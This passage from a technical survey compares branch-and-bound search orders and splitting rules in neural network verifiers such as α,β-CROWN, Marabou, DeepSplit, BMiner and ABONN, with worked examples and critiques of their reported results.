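So far, the verifier has processed one subproblem at a time. Suppose instead that a GPU computes 100 bounds in the time it takes to compute one, and call each batch a round. In the depth-10 tree, the first seven rounds are the same in every order, because at most 64 subproblems are open in each of them and the verifier takes them all. After that, breadth-first search takes the oldest 100 and depth-first search takes the newest 100.

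| Order | Visits, one at a time (fewest / average / most) | Rounds of 100 (fewest / average / most) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 1,024 / 1,536 / 2,047 | 16 / 21.6 / 27 |
| Depth-first | 11 / 1,029 / 2,047 | 11 / 18.7 / 29 |

A perfect order needs 11 visits when subproblems are searched one at a time, or 11 rounds when they are searched in batches. The worst case takes 186 times as long as the best when searching one at a time, but less than three times as long in batches of 100. Depth-first search needs two more rounds than breadth-first search to finish the tree because several of its last batches are only partly full. With batches of 1,024, every order takes 11 rounds.

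The order still matters in larger trees. A complete tree of depth 15 has 65,535 subproblems, and *Fast and Complete* uses batches of 400 for one of its three networks. With batches of 400, searching the whole tree takes about 172 rounds, roughly 11 times the 16 rounds that a perfect order needs. For a verifier that processes one subproblem at a time, the ratio is 4,096.

*Fast and Complete* notes that a verifier can also use a large batch of n subproblems to deepen one leaf by log₂ n levels, about eight for n = 400, instead of splitting many subproblems once. I think the drawback is that the verifier would have to choose all of those splits before seeing the bounds from any of them.

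Batches are smallest on the networks whose bounds need the most memory. MN-BaB sets the batch size by the layer of the split neuron. A split in a late layer needs less memory because it leaves the intervals of all earlier layers unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 network, the batch size rises from 4 for the first layer to 256 for the last. On an MNIST network with 88,500 ReLUs, the batch size ranges from 1 to 8, so the search order has almost its full effect. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once when it splits the inputs of a small controller. When fewer are open, it processes them all together, so the order has no effect.

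### Several workers on one tree

CPU cores can search a tree in parallel by taking subproblems from a shared list, like the queue that Isac and colleagues describe. A core that splits a subproblem can add both halves to the list, or keep one and add only the other.

Suppose four workers each search one quarter of the depth-10 tree depth-first. They need two steps to create the quarters and an average of 260 more to reach the violating leaf, or 262 in total. This is 3.9 times as fast as the single worker's 1,029 steps, close to the expected fourfold speedup.

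Individual instances vary far more. If the violation is in the first leaf, one worker needs 11 visits and four workers are no faster. If it is in the first leaf of the last quarter, one worker needs 1,545 visits, while the fourth of four workers finds it in 11, 140 times sooner. Most of that speedup comes from starting in the right part of the tree, which a single worker with a better order could also do. So when a parallel verifier falsifies an instance much faster than a sequential one, the reason may be its search order more than its extra computing power. For a proof that searches the same tree, four workers can be at most four times as fast.

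### Which order do existing verifiers use?

Zhang and colleagues describe the order of classic branch and bound as "first come, first served", and Fukuda and colleagues call it a naive "breadth-first" exploration. Zhang and colleagues name α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the tools that build on branch and bound, but published descriptions of these tools show more varied search orders than a first-in-first-out queue.

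| Verifier or method | Order of the open subproblems |
|---|---|
| Bunel and colleagues | Lowest bound first |
| α,β-CROWN | Depth-first, in batches |
| BICCOS | Breadth-first, in batches |
| NeuralSAT | Depth-first, with jumps back to earlier decisions |
| Reluplex, Planet, ReluVal, Neurify | No ranking |
| Input halving with interval arithmetic (Boetius and colleagues) | First in, first out |

Bunel and colleagues' framework gave the field its general form of branch and bound. Their general algorithm leaves the order open, with a function called pick_out choosing the next subproblem. In the version they implemented and tested, pick_out takes the subproblem with the smallest lower bound. They expected a good choice to help find low values of the network's output early. Their experiments don't measure whether it did, because all their branch-and-bound variants use the same order and differ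 only in how they split and bound.

The early GPU verifier in *Fast and Complete* selects its batches with a parallel version of Bunel and colleagues' procedure, which suggests lowest-bound-first order, although the description doesn't specify the ranking. α,β-CROWN later moved away from that order. When it splits inputs, it keeps the open subproblems on a stack and takes a batch from the top, and its ReLU-splitting search also tends to be depth-first. BICCOS uses the same family of bounds but searches breadth-first because of its cuts.

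Bunel and colleagues also reviewed four older tools and found that none of them ranks its subproblems. ReluVal and Neurify enumerate them, and Planet iterates over those it hasn't yet ruled out. In Reluplex, the SMT core determines the order; this is the part of the solver that handles logical case splits. Such a core normally searches depth-first, making one decision after another and undoing recent ones when it reaches a contradiction. Marabou, Reluplex's successor, has the same kind of core. NeuralSAT also searches depth-first, apart from its jumps.

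The MN-BaB paper presents its bounding method and splitting rule as its two key components and doesn't include the search order, which is typical of the field. Intelligent Control Lab's *Branching* documents an exception, a toolbox that has separate modules for searching and splitting and offers both breadth-first and depth-first search. This separation makes it easy to change only the order.

"First come, first served" is therefore accurate for a few methods and wrong for several of the best-known ones. It is more accurate to say that most of these tools don't rank subproblems by how likely they are to contain a violation. But a stack also ignores that likelihood, and in the depth-10 tree it averages 1,029 visits, compared with 1,536 for a queue. A speedup over a queue is therefore weak evidence that a new ranking works. Lowest-bound-first search with the same bounds and splits would be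 a much harder baseline to beat, and it has been available since Bunel and colleagues' framework.

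## How much computation should go into choosing and checking each split?

The splitting rule determines which subproblems exist, so it can shrink the tree that a proof requires, whereas search order can't. In a toy network from *Learning to Split*, splitting one neuron lets the verifier discard half of the problem immediately, while splitting another only adds the constraint x₁ ≤ x₂ to one half and x₁ ≥ x₂ to the other, so the verifier has to keep splitting.

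Finding a good split takes time. A finished tree with n leaves has n − 1 splits and 2n − 1 subproblems, so the verifier makes about one decision for every two bounds it computes. If each decision takes as long as computing two bounds, a splitting rule has to halve the size of the tree to match the total time of a rule whose decisions take almost no time.

The most thorough rule, strong branching, comes from integer programming. It tries every possible split, bounds both halves and keeps the split with the best result. With N unstable neurons, each decision requires computing 2N bounds. One MNIST network in Bunel and colleagues' experiments has 4,804 ReLUs, and each of its linear programs takes more than two seconds. If all the ReLUs were unstable, strong branching would need over five hours to choose the first split, but the time limit was one hour.

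### Estimating the effect of a split

Bunel and colleagues' rule, BaBSR, replaces these trials with an estimate. A single backward pass through the network gives each ReLU a coefficient ν, which is positive if a larger output from that ReLU would lower the safety margin. For a ReLU with interval [l, u] and bias b, let ρ = u/(u − l). The score is

s = |min(ρνb, (ρ − 1)νb) − ρl · max(0, ν)|.

The last term is the height of the triangle's upper line at z = 0, weighted by ν. The first term accounts for the bias, whose contribution to the bound changes once the sign of the ReLU's input is fixed. In the two-neuron example from the first section, B has ν = 1, b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.75, so its score is |−0.125 + 0.375| = 0.25. A has no bias and a negative ν, so its score is 0. BaBSR therefore correctly splits B.

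BaBSR's estimate takes little computation because it changes only the neuron's own terms and keeps the rest of the network fixed. This works badly when neurons in the same layer are highly correlated, because fixing one shifts the intervals of the others. On synthetic networks that Bunel and colleagues built to have such layers, BaBSR was among the worst ReLU-splitting methods.

The scores may also become less reliable deeper in the tree. On the network with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR clearly beat a solver based on integer programming. On a smaller version with 1,226 ReLUs, it won on the easy instances but lost narrowly on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the rough estimates stop being useful after many splits, and BaBSR has time to make at least ten times as many on the smaller network. They didn't test this explanation directly.

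*DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) added the indirect effect of a split, one of the effects that BaBSR leaves out. Splitting a neuron removes its own relaxation error, which the paper calls the direct effect. The indirect effect is that the split also narrows the intervals of neurons in later layers, which tightens their relaxations.

DeepSplit estimates the indirect effect by working backwards from the last hidden layer. For example, if splitting neuron 1 would lower the upper end of neuron 2's interval from 1.0 to 0.8, DeepSplit treats this as removing a fifth of neuron 2's error and adds a fifth of neuron 2's score to neuron 1's. Neuron 2's score already includes its own effects on later layers, so the estimate also includes effects that pass through several neurons in turn.

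On a two-layer MNIST network, leaving out the indirect score raised the average number of branches 20-fold, from 8,643 to 174,040, and the running time 13.6-fold. The indirect score therefore made each branch take up to 1.5 times as long, but it still saved time overall because the tree was one-twentieth the size. Bounding mattered even more in the same experiment, where the number of branches rose 170-fold when Henriksen and Lomuscio removed one of DeepSplit's two forms of bound propagation.

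### Trying out a shortlist

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* introduced filtered smart branching (FSB) in 2021. FSB uses two scores that take little compute to pick at most two candidates from each layer. It then computes a quick bound on each of the two halves that splitting a candidate would create, and splits the candidate whose worse half has the highest bound. In a network with five hidden layers, this takes at most 20 quick bounds per decision.

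A quick bound takes one pass of bound propagation, whereas the verifier's main bounding method takes many because it optimizes its bounds step by step. FSB's trials are practical because they use quick bounds. BaBSR's score can be high when only one half improves, so one of FSB's scores is a variant that favours splits that improve both halves.

The same paper also gives a rule for how much work should go into checking a split. More optimization steps give a tighter bound, but the verifier could use that time for further splits instead, so the rule compares how much each would improve the bound. Suppose that recent splits have raised the bound by 0.02 on average, and that doubling the number of steps would raise it by 0.05. Per unit of time, the extra steps would raise the bound by 0.05/2 = 0.025, which is more than 0.02, so the verifier switches to the tighter setting. This usually happens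 deep in the tree, where each further split improves the bound less.

However, the paper computes the neurons' intervals only once, at the root, and reports that the time saved is worth the looser bounds.

### Looking two splits ahead

FSB became the standard rule in α,β-CROWN. Davis and colleagues treat it as a special case of lookahead, a method from logic solvers in which the program simulates several splits before making one. Their version looks two splits ahead:

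1. Use a cheap score to select a few unstable neurons, 10 in Marabou and 15 in α,β-CROWN.
2. For each candidate, save the verifier's state and simulate the split by adding each sign constraint in turn and propagating bounds.
3. In each half, let an ordinary splitting rule choose a second neuron, and simulate that split too.
4. Score the four resulting subproblems and combine their scores into one for the candidate.
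5. Restore the saved state and split the candidate with the highest score.
6. After the first five levels of the tree, go back to the ordinary rule.

In Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons become stable. If a split stabilizes a neurons in one half and b in the other, its balance score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that stabilizes 9 neurons in one half and 1 in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8, while a split that stabilizes 5 in each scores 25/11, or about 2.3. With two levels of splits, the formula first combines the scores within each half and then combines the two results.

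Balanced splits are preferable because the harder half accounts for most of the total work. Suppose each half starts with 20 unstable neurons and, in the worst case, the verifier has to check every sign pattern of the neurons that remain unstable. Stabilizing nine neurons in one half and one in the other leaves 2¹¹ + 2¹⁹, or about 526,000 patterns. Stabilizing five in each half, for the same total of ten, leaves 2 × 2¹⁵, or about 66,000.

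Lookahead takes a lot of computation. It simulates six subproblems for each candidate, two after the first split and four after the second, so ten candidates require 60 rounds of bound propagation for one decision. Because lookahead is limited to the top five levels of the tree, which contain at most 31 subproblems, it requires at most 1,860 rounds however large the tree becomes.

Good decisions also matter most at the top of the tree. A split that tightens the relaxation in neither half leaves two problems as hard as the original, which doubles the work below it. Such a split doubles the whole proof if it happens at the root, but affects only about a thousandth of the proof at depth 10 of a complete tree.

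Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in Marabou with a limit of 30 minutes per instance. The largest relative gain was on NAP, a benchmark whose specifications cover wide regions of inputs that produce similar patterns of neuron activity. With BaBSR as the ordinary rule, lookahead raised the number of solved instances from 30 to 47 out of 235, an increase of 57%. With Marabou's own pseudo-impact rule, the number rose from 19 to 24. On 2,000 MNIST instances, the relative gains were much smaller, from 1,082 to 1,101 with BaBSR and from 1,073 to 1,083 with pseudo-impact.

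The 57% figure depends heavily on the settings. Lookahead on five levels solved 47 instances, but lookahead on one, four, six or eight levels solved only 36. There is no obvious reason why five should be so much better than both four and six. The 47 instances took 3.7 seconds on average, so none can have taken more than about three minutes, yet plain BaBSR failed to solve many of them in half an hour. The first few splits on NAP therefore seem to determine whether Marabou finishes quickly or not at all, and part of the gain may be luck in those splits.

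The extra computation can save time on hard instances but add time on easy ones. On one easy instance, lookahead increased Marabou's running time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, and lookahead itself took 87.5% of the longer time. On one hard instance, it reduced the running time from 538 to 66 seconds, and lookahead took 10.6% of the shorter time. There is no way to tell in advance whether an instance is easy or hard, but a verifier could run the ordinary rule for a few seconds and start again with lookahead if the instance is still unsolved.

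Lookahead helped α,β-CROWN less because it already used FSB. Across six benchmarks, lookahead raised the number of solved instances from 617 to 619. On certified instances that required branching, the average speedup was between 15% and 24%, depending on the benchmark. Using lookahead only for the first round of splits, instead of the first five, solved the same number of instances and changed the times little, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first decision.

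### Splitting the neurons behind a spurious counterexample

Whenever a bound is inconclusive, the verifier finds a spurious counterexample, an input that shows where the relaxation is too loose. None of the rules above uses this input, but *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses it to choose the next split. Its method, DRG-BaB, looks for the neurons whose relaxation error made the spurious counterexample possible.

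Their example has two unstable neurons with equal weight. The wide one has the interval [−2, 18] and the upper line 0.9z + 1.8. The narrow one has the interval [−4, 4] and the upper line 0.5z + 2. At the spurious counterexample, the wide neuron's input is 8, where its upper line gives 9 and its true output is 8, so the gap is 1. The narrow neuron's input is 0, where its upper line gives 2 and its true output is 0, so the gap is 2. A rule that splits the widest interval would wrongly choose the wide neuron, although the narrow one has the larger gap.

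The example is less of a problem for BaBSR. If the biases are zero, BaBSR compares the heights of the upper lines at z = 0, which are 1.8 for the wide neuron and 2.0 for the narrow one, so it also chooses the narrow neuron. But if the wide neuron's interval were [−3, 17], its upper line would have a height of 2.55 at z = 0 and a gap of only 1.35 at z = 8. BaBSR would then split the wide neuron, while DRG-BaB would still split the narrow one.

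DRG-BaB multiplies each gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound. It counts only gaps at upper lines, because optimizing the slopes already reduces the gaps at lower lines. The two ends of the interval fix the upper line, so only a split or a narrower interval can improve it. Bound propagation already produces the coefficients and the counterexample, so the rule needs no trial bounds.

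The table compares the three rules inside α,β-CROWN, on three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network.

| Network | Mean branches: BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB | Mean seconds: BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.80 | 7.07 | 10.27 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.18 | 30.90 | 19.61 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.66 | 29.37 | 26.11 |
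| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.53 | 9.64 | 8.40 |

FSB built the smallest trees on all four networks and was the fastest on three. DRG-BaB did better than BaBSR on Deep and Base but worse on Wide and ConvBig. On Wide, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the instances, so its higher average must come from a few very hard instances.

The fall in average branches from 1,699 to 8 on the Deep network is also less impressive than it looks, because BaBSR's median there was one branch. In a set of 100 instances, a single one that needed 170,000 branches would be enough to produce BaBSR's average. DRG-BaB and FSB both had a median of zero branches, but their median times were 7.04 and 10.29 seconds. The splitting rule can hardly explain a three-second difference on instances that need no splits, so part of FSB's apparent overhead probably has another cause.

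When Li and colleagues changed DRG-BaB to measure the gaps at the centre of the input region instead of at the counterexample, the average number of branches rose from 8 to 11 on Deep and from 52,884 to 79,847 on Wide. When they also counted gaps at the lower lines, the number rose from 9 to 976 on Deep and from 227 to 1,334 on Wide, averaged over the instances that both versions solved. Ignoring the lower-line gaps, which the verifier can correct by itself, therefore seems to matter more than using the counterexample.

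### Skipping subproblems along a path

The rules so far are meant to make the tree smaller. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BMiner, which is meant to avoid computing some of the bounds in the tree. On a path from the root to a proved leaf, the bounds start negative and eventually become positive. Ordinary branch and bound computes every one of them. If the bounds rise steadily, the verifier can skip some of them as it searches for the point where the sign changes.

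The simpler version uses exponential search. It computes bounds with 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 splits added to the starting subproblem, stopping when a bound is positive. A binary search between the last two depths then finds the first positive bound. If that bound is at depth 13, the doubling steps test depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the binary search tests 12, 14 and 13. This takes nine bounds instead of the 14 needed to test every depth from 0 to 13.

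The proved subproblem covers only one side of each split on the path, so BMiner adds the other sides to its list, each as the start of a new path. The batch splits in *Fast and Complete* create every combination of signs at once, whereas BMiner follows one combination and leaves the others for later.

Exponential search saves time only in lopsided trees with some long paths, because jumps don't help on short ones. If the sign changes at depth 3, exponential search needs five bounds instead of four. Most paths are short because each new path starts partway down the tree. In the complete depth-10 tree from the earlier sections, half of the 1,024 paths consist of a single leaf. If every leaf in that tree is provable and no subproblem above the leaves is, exponential search needs 2,116 bounds, slightly more than the usual 2,047.

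For a fixed tree, skipping bounds can save at most half of them, because every leaf needs its own positive bound and just over half of the subproblems in a binary tree are leaves. A better splitting rule has no such limit, and DeepSplit's indirect score gave a 20-fold reduction.

The second version of BMiner uses the size of the bounds as well as their sign. It draws a straight line through the root's bound and the latest bound on the path and jumps to the depth where the line reaches zero. If the root has a bound of −3 and the subproblem at depth 4 has −2, the bound has risen by 0.25 per split, so the next jump goes to depth 12. If the bound there is −0.5, the new line reaches zero at depth 14.4, and BMiner tries depth 15. Once it finds a positive bound, it narrows the range in the same way and finishes with a binary search.

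### When the bounds don't rise steadily

Both versions assume that lower bounds rise with depth. This is always true with the triangle relaxation and a linear programming solver, because each split leaves a relaxation inside the previous one. α,β-CROWN instead searches for good slopes in each subproblem, and the slopes it finds after a split may be worse than those before it, so the bound can fall.

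Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens in α,β-CROWN's trees. On four of their five networks, the bounds never fell along 97% to 99% of the paths. On the fifth, an MNIST network with four hidden layers, the figure was 72%, though the bound fell in only 3.4% of the steps from one subproblem to the next. These two figures are consistent, since a 3.4% chance of a fall at each step leaves about 71% of ten-step paths without one. After 69% to 99.7% of the falls, depending on the network, one more split raised the bound above its level before the fall.

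A fall in the bound can't make BMiner's result wrong, because BMiner still closes a subproblem only when its bound is positive. But the fall can waste time. Suppose the bound is positive at depth 3, slightly negative at depth 4 and positive again from depth 5. Ordinary branch and bound stops at depth 3. Exponential search skips depth 3, gets a negative bound at depth 4 and ends up at depth 5. It then has two additional subproblems to prove, both inside the one that was already provable at depth 3.

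In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the speedup over depth-first search was about the same on paths with and without a fall. The second version of BMiner had a median speedup close to 1 in both groups, so it saved little or no time on a typical path. Its gains came from a minority of long paths, some of which it finished more than five times as fast as depth-first search.

The jumps also affect which neurons BMiner splits. To jump k levels, BMiner scores the neurons once and splits the k with the highest scores, instead of scoring them again after each split. This saves k − 1 rounds of scoring, but if two of those neurons are closely related, the second split may achieve little after the first.

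On 500 instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, exponential search reduced the average running time by about 4% compared with α,β-CROWN. The second version reduced it by 17% to 30%, depending on the network. On single instances, the second version's effect on running time ranged from a 44.7% reduction to a 16.7% increase.

Fewer bounds may not explain the difference between the two versions. Ren and colleagues counted the subproblems that each version visited on two instances where the second was faster. On paths with 16 to 40 splits, the second version needed about 6 visits and exponential search about 11. Exponential search needed fewer visits on paths with fewer than eight splits, which were far more common. Multiplying the averages by the number of paths gives slightly more visits in total for the second version on both instances, about 724 versus 716 on one and about 12,500 versus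 12,200 on the other.

The reduction of 17% to 30% may not carry over to GPUs, where people normally run α,β-CROWN. Ren and colleagues ran their experiments on an eight-core CPU and leave GPUs for future work. On a GPU, α,β-CROWN processes subproblems in batches, so skipping one saves little if the batch had room for it. BMiner's jumps also have to happen one after another.

### Certified or falsified instances?

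Three of the comparisons are detailed enough to show which kind of instance benefited. VeriNet, in the first row, is Henriksen and Lomuscio's earlier verifier, which uses only the direct effect of a split.

| Comparison | Additional certified instances | Additional falsified instances |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSplit against VeriNet, convolutional networks | 52 (188 to 240) | 0 (42 in both) |
| Lookahead against FSB, in α,β-CROWN | 2 | 0 |
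| BMiner (second version) against α,β-CROWN | 9 (364 to 373) | 5 (7 to 12) |

The gains are mostly on certified instances. The first row compares whole tools, so DeepSplit's better bounds also contributed to its 52 additional proofs. Li and colleagues don't report certified instances separately for DRG-BaB, and neither do Davis and colleagues for Marabou.

One reason is that these rules aim to raise lower bounds. FSB, for example, chooses the split whose worse half has the highest bound. If the specification holds, a high enough bound lets the verifier close that half. A half that contains a violation keeps a negative bound however good the split is, so the verifier can't close it. Tighter relaxations still help, because they make the verifier's candidate counterexamples more likely to be real. But a rule that balances the two halves doesn't show which one contains the violation.

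In theory, BMiner has a further advantage on falsified instances, because no bound is positive along a path that leads to a violation, so exponential search keeps doubling its jumps. In a network with 512 ReLUs, it can fix all of them after computing 11 bounds, while splitting them one at a time takes 513. In practice, exponential search falsified only one more instance than α,β-CROWN. Three of the second version's five additional violations were on a single MNIST network.

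These numbers are small compared with the effect of searching for violations directly. On the same 500 instances, Zhang and colleagues' verifier Oliva, which orders its search to find counterexamples first, falsified 44 but certified only 284, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN and 373 for BMiner. Since the tools also differ in other ways, the experiment doesn't show how much of either gap is due to search order.

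## How does Monte Carlo tree search decide which subproblem to open?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) weighs how promising a branch looks against how much work has already gone into it. It comes from game-playing programs, which use it to divide a limited number of trial games among the possible moves. Fukuda and colleagues adapted it to neural network verification in a tool called ABONN, which solved 397 of 552 instances. Breadth-first search with the same bounds and splitting rule solved 230.

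### UCB1 and game trees

The balancing rule comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best average so far may never return to a better one that paid little at first. A gambler who plays every machine the same number of times wastes most of the plays on poor ones.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1, which always plays the machine j with the highest value of

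x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is the machine's average reward so far, nⱼ is the number of times the gambler has played it, and n is the total number of plays. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks with every play of machine j and grows slowly while the gambler plays the others. Auer and colleagues derive it from a confidence interval, so the machine's true average is very unlikely to exceed the sum of the two terms.

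If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a machine's true average is Δ below the best one's, UCB1 plays that machine at most 8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3 times on average in n plays. With two machines that pay 0.9 and 0.6 on average, UCB1 plays the worse one at most 823 times on average in the first 10,000 plays. The average number of plays of worse machines grows only logarithmically with n, and no rule can achieve slower growth for a large class of payout distributions.

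MCTS applies the same idea to a tree. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, describe four steps, which a program repeats until its time runs out:

1. Selection: start at the root and keep choosing a child until reaching a node that still has untried moves.
2. Expansion: add one or more of its children to the tree.
3. Simulation: play the game to the end from there, in the simplest case with random moves.
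4. Back-propagation: use the result to update the visit count and average reward of every node on the path.

If six of the ten simulated games through a node were wins, its reward is 0.6. Another win raises this to 7/11, or 0.64.

Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006) proposed using UCB1 for the selection step and called the result UCT. Each node becomes a bandit problem, with its children as the machines. Their payouts drift because the search makes better choices further down the tree as it learns more. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with a suitably scaled bonus, the chance of choosing a wrong move at the root still falls to zero as the number of simulated games grows.

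### Bounds instead of simulated games

Random simulation doesn't suit a branch-and-bound tree. Choosing the signs of all the remaining ReLUs at random would usually give a combination that no input can produce, so the simulation would reveal almost nothing about the subproblem.

Integer programming has the same difficulty. Sabharwal, Samulowitz and Reddy applied UCT to its search trees long before ABONN, in *Guiding Combinatorial Optimization with UCT* (2012). *Solving Mixed Integer Linear Programs by Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes their variant, which guides the solver CPLEX early in a search. The variant replaces the simulated games with linear relaxation lower bounds that a solver computes anyway.

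Hendel wrote a selector based on the same idea for SCIP, another integer-programming solver. It starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score. The score is the negative of the child's estimated value, plus a weighted term that compares the child's visits with its parent's. The minus sign favours low values, as in lowest-bound-first search, while the visit term favours branches the solver has explored less.

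Lowest-bound-first search is already hard to beat at proving a solution optimal, so exploring other branches can help an integer-programming solver mainly by finding good solutions sooner. It could help a verifier more, because a verifier stops at the first violation it finds.

### Counterexample potentiality

ABONN also uses the relaxation instead of simulated games. It gives each subproblem a score called counterexample potentiality, which is meant to reflect how likely the subproblem is to contain a violation:

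- −∞ if p̂ > 0, because the subproblem is proved
- +∞ if p̂ < 0 and the counterexample is real
- λ · d/K + (1 − λ) · p̂/p̂min otherwise

Here d is the subproblem's depth, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 (0.5 by default). Fukuda and colleagues don't define p̂min, but the score stays between 0 and 1 only if p̂min is the lowest bound in the tree, which is normally the root's.

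The depth term reflects how much to trust a negative bound. Relaxations tighten with depth, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is stronger evidence of a violation. The other term favours subproblems where the relaxation breaks the specification by a wide margin.

In practice the depth term is tiny. CIFAR-10 Deep, the largest network in the experiments, has 6,756 ReLUs. At λ = 0.5, a subproblem at depth 20 gains 0.5 × 20/6,756, or about 0.0015, from its depth. A bound lower by 0.3% of p̂min has the same effect. On the smallest network, which has 512 ReLUs, the same depth adds about 0.02.

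Bounds rise with depth, so a search that opens the subproblem with the lowest bound first tends to return to shallow subproblems. The depth term could counteract this, but at λ = 0.5 it outweighs the rise only if a split raises the bound by less than |p̂min|/K, which is 0.0004 for p̂min = −2.7 and K = 6,756 ReLUs. A useful split will nearly always raise the bound by more. Dividing by the greatest depth reached so far, instead of by K, would give depth a real influence.

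### One round of ABONN

ABONN keeps the whole tree in memory and stores two numbers for each subproblem. One is its reward R, and the other is the number of nodes in the subtree below it, counting the subproblem itself. Each round has five steps:

1. Start at the root. As long as the current subproblem already has children, move to the child with the higher selection score.
2. On reaching a subproblem without children, let the splitting rule choose a ReLU, split the subproblem and compute the bounds of both halves.
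3. Set the reward of each half to its counterexample potentiality.
4. Return to the root along the same path, setting each reward to the larger of the two children's rewards and updating the node counts.
5. Stop if the root's reward is +∞, which means a violation, or −∞, which means a proof. Otherwise begin another round.

The selection score of child j is

Rⱼ + c √(2 ln N / Nⱼ),

where Nⱼ is the number of nodes in the child's subtree and N is the number in its parent's. UCB1 corresponds to c = 1, but ABONN's default is 0.2.

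Suppose one child has a reward of 0.40 and about 90 nodes, while its sibling has a reward of 0.30 and about 10. The parent's subtree then has about 100 nodes. With c = 0.2, the bonuses are 0.064 and 0.192, so the scores are

- 0.40 + 0.064 = 0.464
- 0.30 + 0.192 = 0.492

and ABONN chooses the sibling, despite its lower reward. If the next splits leave both rewards unchanged, the sibling's score falls to 0.463 once it has 14 nodes, and the search goes back to the first child. With c = 1, the search would stay with the sibling until it had about 54 nodes.

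Step 4 follows Fukuda and colleagues' prose description. Their pseudocode instead passes up the children's own potentiality scores. This must be a misprint, because a real counterexample several levels down would then never change the root's reward to +∞, and the search wouldn't stop. The later algorithms in Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Fukuda's, pass up the children's rewards.

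The extra bookkeeping takes little time. A path of 20 splits requires 20 comparisons on the way down and 20 updates on the way back, far less work than computing two bounds. Using a GPU well is harder. Each round produces only two new subproblems, and the next choice depends on their bounds, so to fill a large batch ABONN would have to choose many subproblems before it had results for any of them. Browne and colleagues survey several ways to run MCTS in parallel, but Fukuda and colleagues don't test any.

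### The example tree

In Fukuda and colleagues' example tree from the first section, the root has a bound of −2.7 and its halves have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. At λ = 0.5, the bound terms of the two halves are 0.467 and 0.491. Their depth terms are equal, and so are their bonuses, since each subtree has one node. ABONN therefore splits the half with −2.65, which leads to the real counterexample, and the search ends after five visits.

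Breadth-first search needs seven visits because it queued the −2.52 subproblem before the −2.65 one, so it processes both halves of the −2.52 subproblem first. If it had started with −2.65, it would also have needed at most five visits.

Lowest-bound-first search also takes five visits, because −2.65 is the lowest open bound after the first split. The example therefore shows why a verifier should use its bounds to choose a branch, but not any benefit from counting nodes, which MCTS adds.

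### How much of MCTS is left?

Despite the name "Monte Carlo", ABONN does no random sampling, because it has no simulation step. UCB1 is also deterministic. In a bandit problem the randomness comes from the machines, and in a game program it comes mostly from the simulated games. A relaxation gives the same bound every time, so ABONN makes the same choices whenever it runs on the same instance. Zhang and colleagues see this as a weakness, since running ABONN again won't help if the score misdirected the search the first time.

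ABONN also propagates the maximum reward up the tree, whereas standard MCTS uses the average. The maximum suits a search for a single violation. Suppose one branch has ten open subproblems, one scoring 0.45 and nine scoring 0.05, and another branch has ten that all score 0.20. The averages are 0.09 and 0.20, so using the average would favour the second branch, although the most suspicious subproblem is in the first.

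The maximum of several random simulation results can be misleading because it favors lucky ones. On random game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári tested a Monte Carlo method that passes the best value for whichever player is to move up the tree. It chose the wrong move more often than plain Monte Carlo planning, although it would eventually have converged. ABONN avoids this problem because its bounds contain no sampling noise. They can still be misleading, but only because the relaxation is loose, and recomputing the same bound wouldn't correct that.

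These changes remove the basis for UCB1's guarantee. Auer and colleagues assume that each machine's rewards have a fixed mean, and the bonus measures how far an average of nⱼ samples might be from that mean. Kocsis and Szepesvári allow the mean to change over time, but their proof still needs the averages to converge. ABONN's reward is neither a sample nor an average. Its score lies between 0 and 1 for every open subproblem, but nothing links the size of the bonus to the chance that a subproblem contains a violation.

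Even if UCB1's guarantee held, it would only limit the total reward that a gambler loses by playing inferior machines, but a verifier gains nothing from opening many high-scoring subproblems unless one of them produces a counterexample. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best form of MCTS even for choosing actions one after another, where it is most popular.

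The search still never abandons an open branch for good, because a child's bonus keeps rising as the rest of the tree grows, until the search returns to it. But these returns can be very rare. If the rewards in the worked example stayed at 0.40 and 0.30, the weaker child would receive only about 87 of the first 100,000 nodes and 108 of the first million.

In a real search, a branch's reward changes because splitting its best subproblem produces two that usually have higher bounds. If the lowest bound in the branch rises from −2.2 to −1.6 and p̂min is −2.7, the branch's reward falls from about 0.41 to 0.30. In a long search, these drops probably cause more switches between branches than the bonus does. Lowest-bound-first search also switches branches because bounds rise.

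### Between lowest-bound-first and breadth-first

The parameter c determines how closely ABONN resembles the older search orders. At c = 0 there is no bonus, so ABONN always follows the higher reward. Each reward is the highest potentiality among the open subproblems below it, so the path from the root leads to the open subproblem with the highest potentiality in the tree. A priority queue ordered by potentiality would make the same choice. Since the depth term hardly matters on the CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN with c = 0 is almost the same as lowest-bound-first search there.

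If c is very large, the bonus outweighs any difference in reward. The search then always enters the smaller of two open subtrees, which keeps the tree balanced and gives an order close to breadth-first. With a moderate c, the search follows the bounds most of the time but divides the work more evenly between branches.

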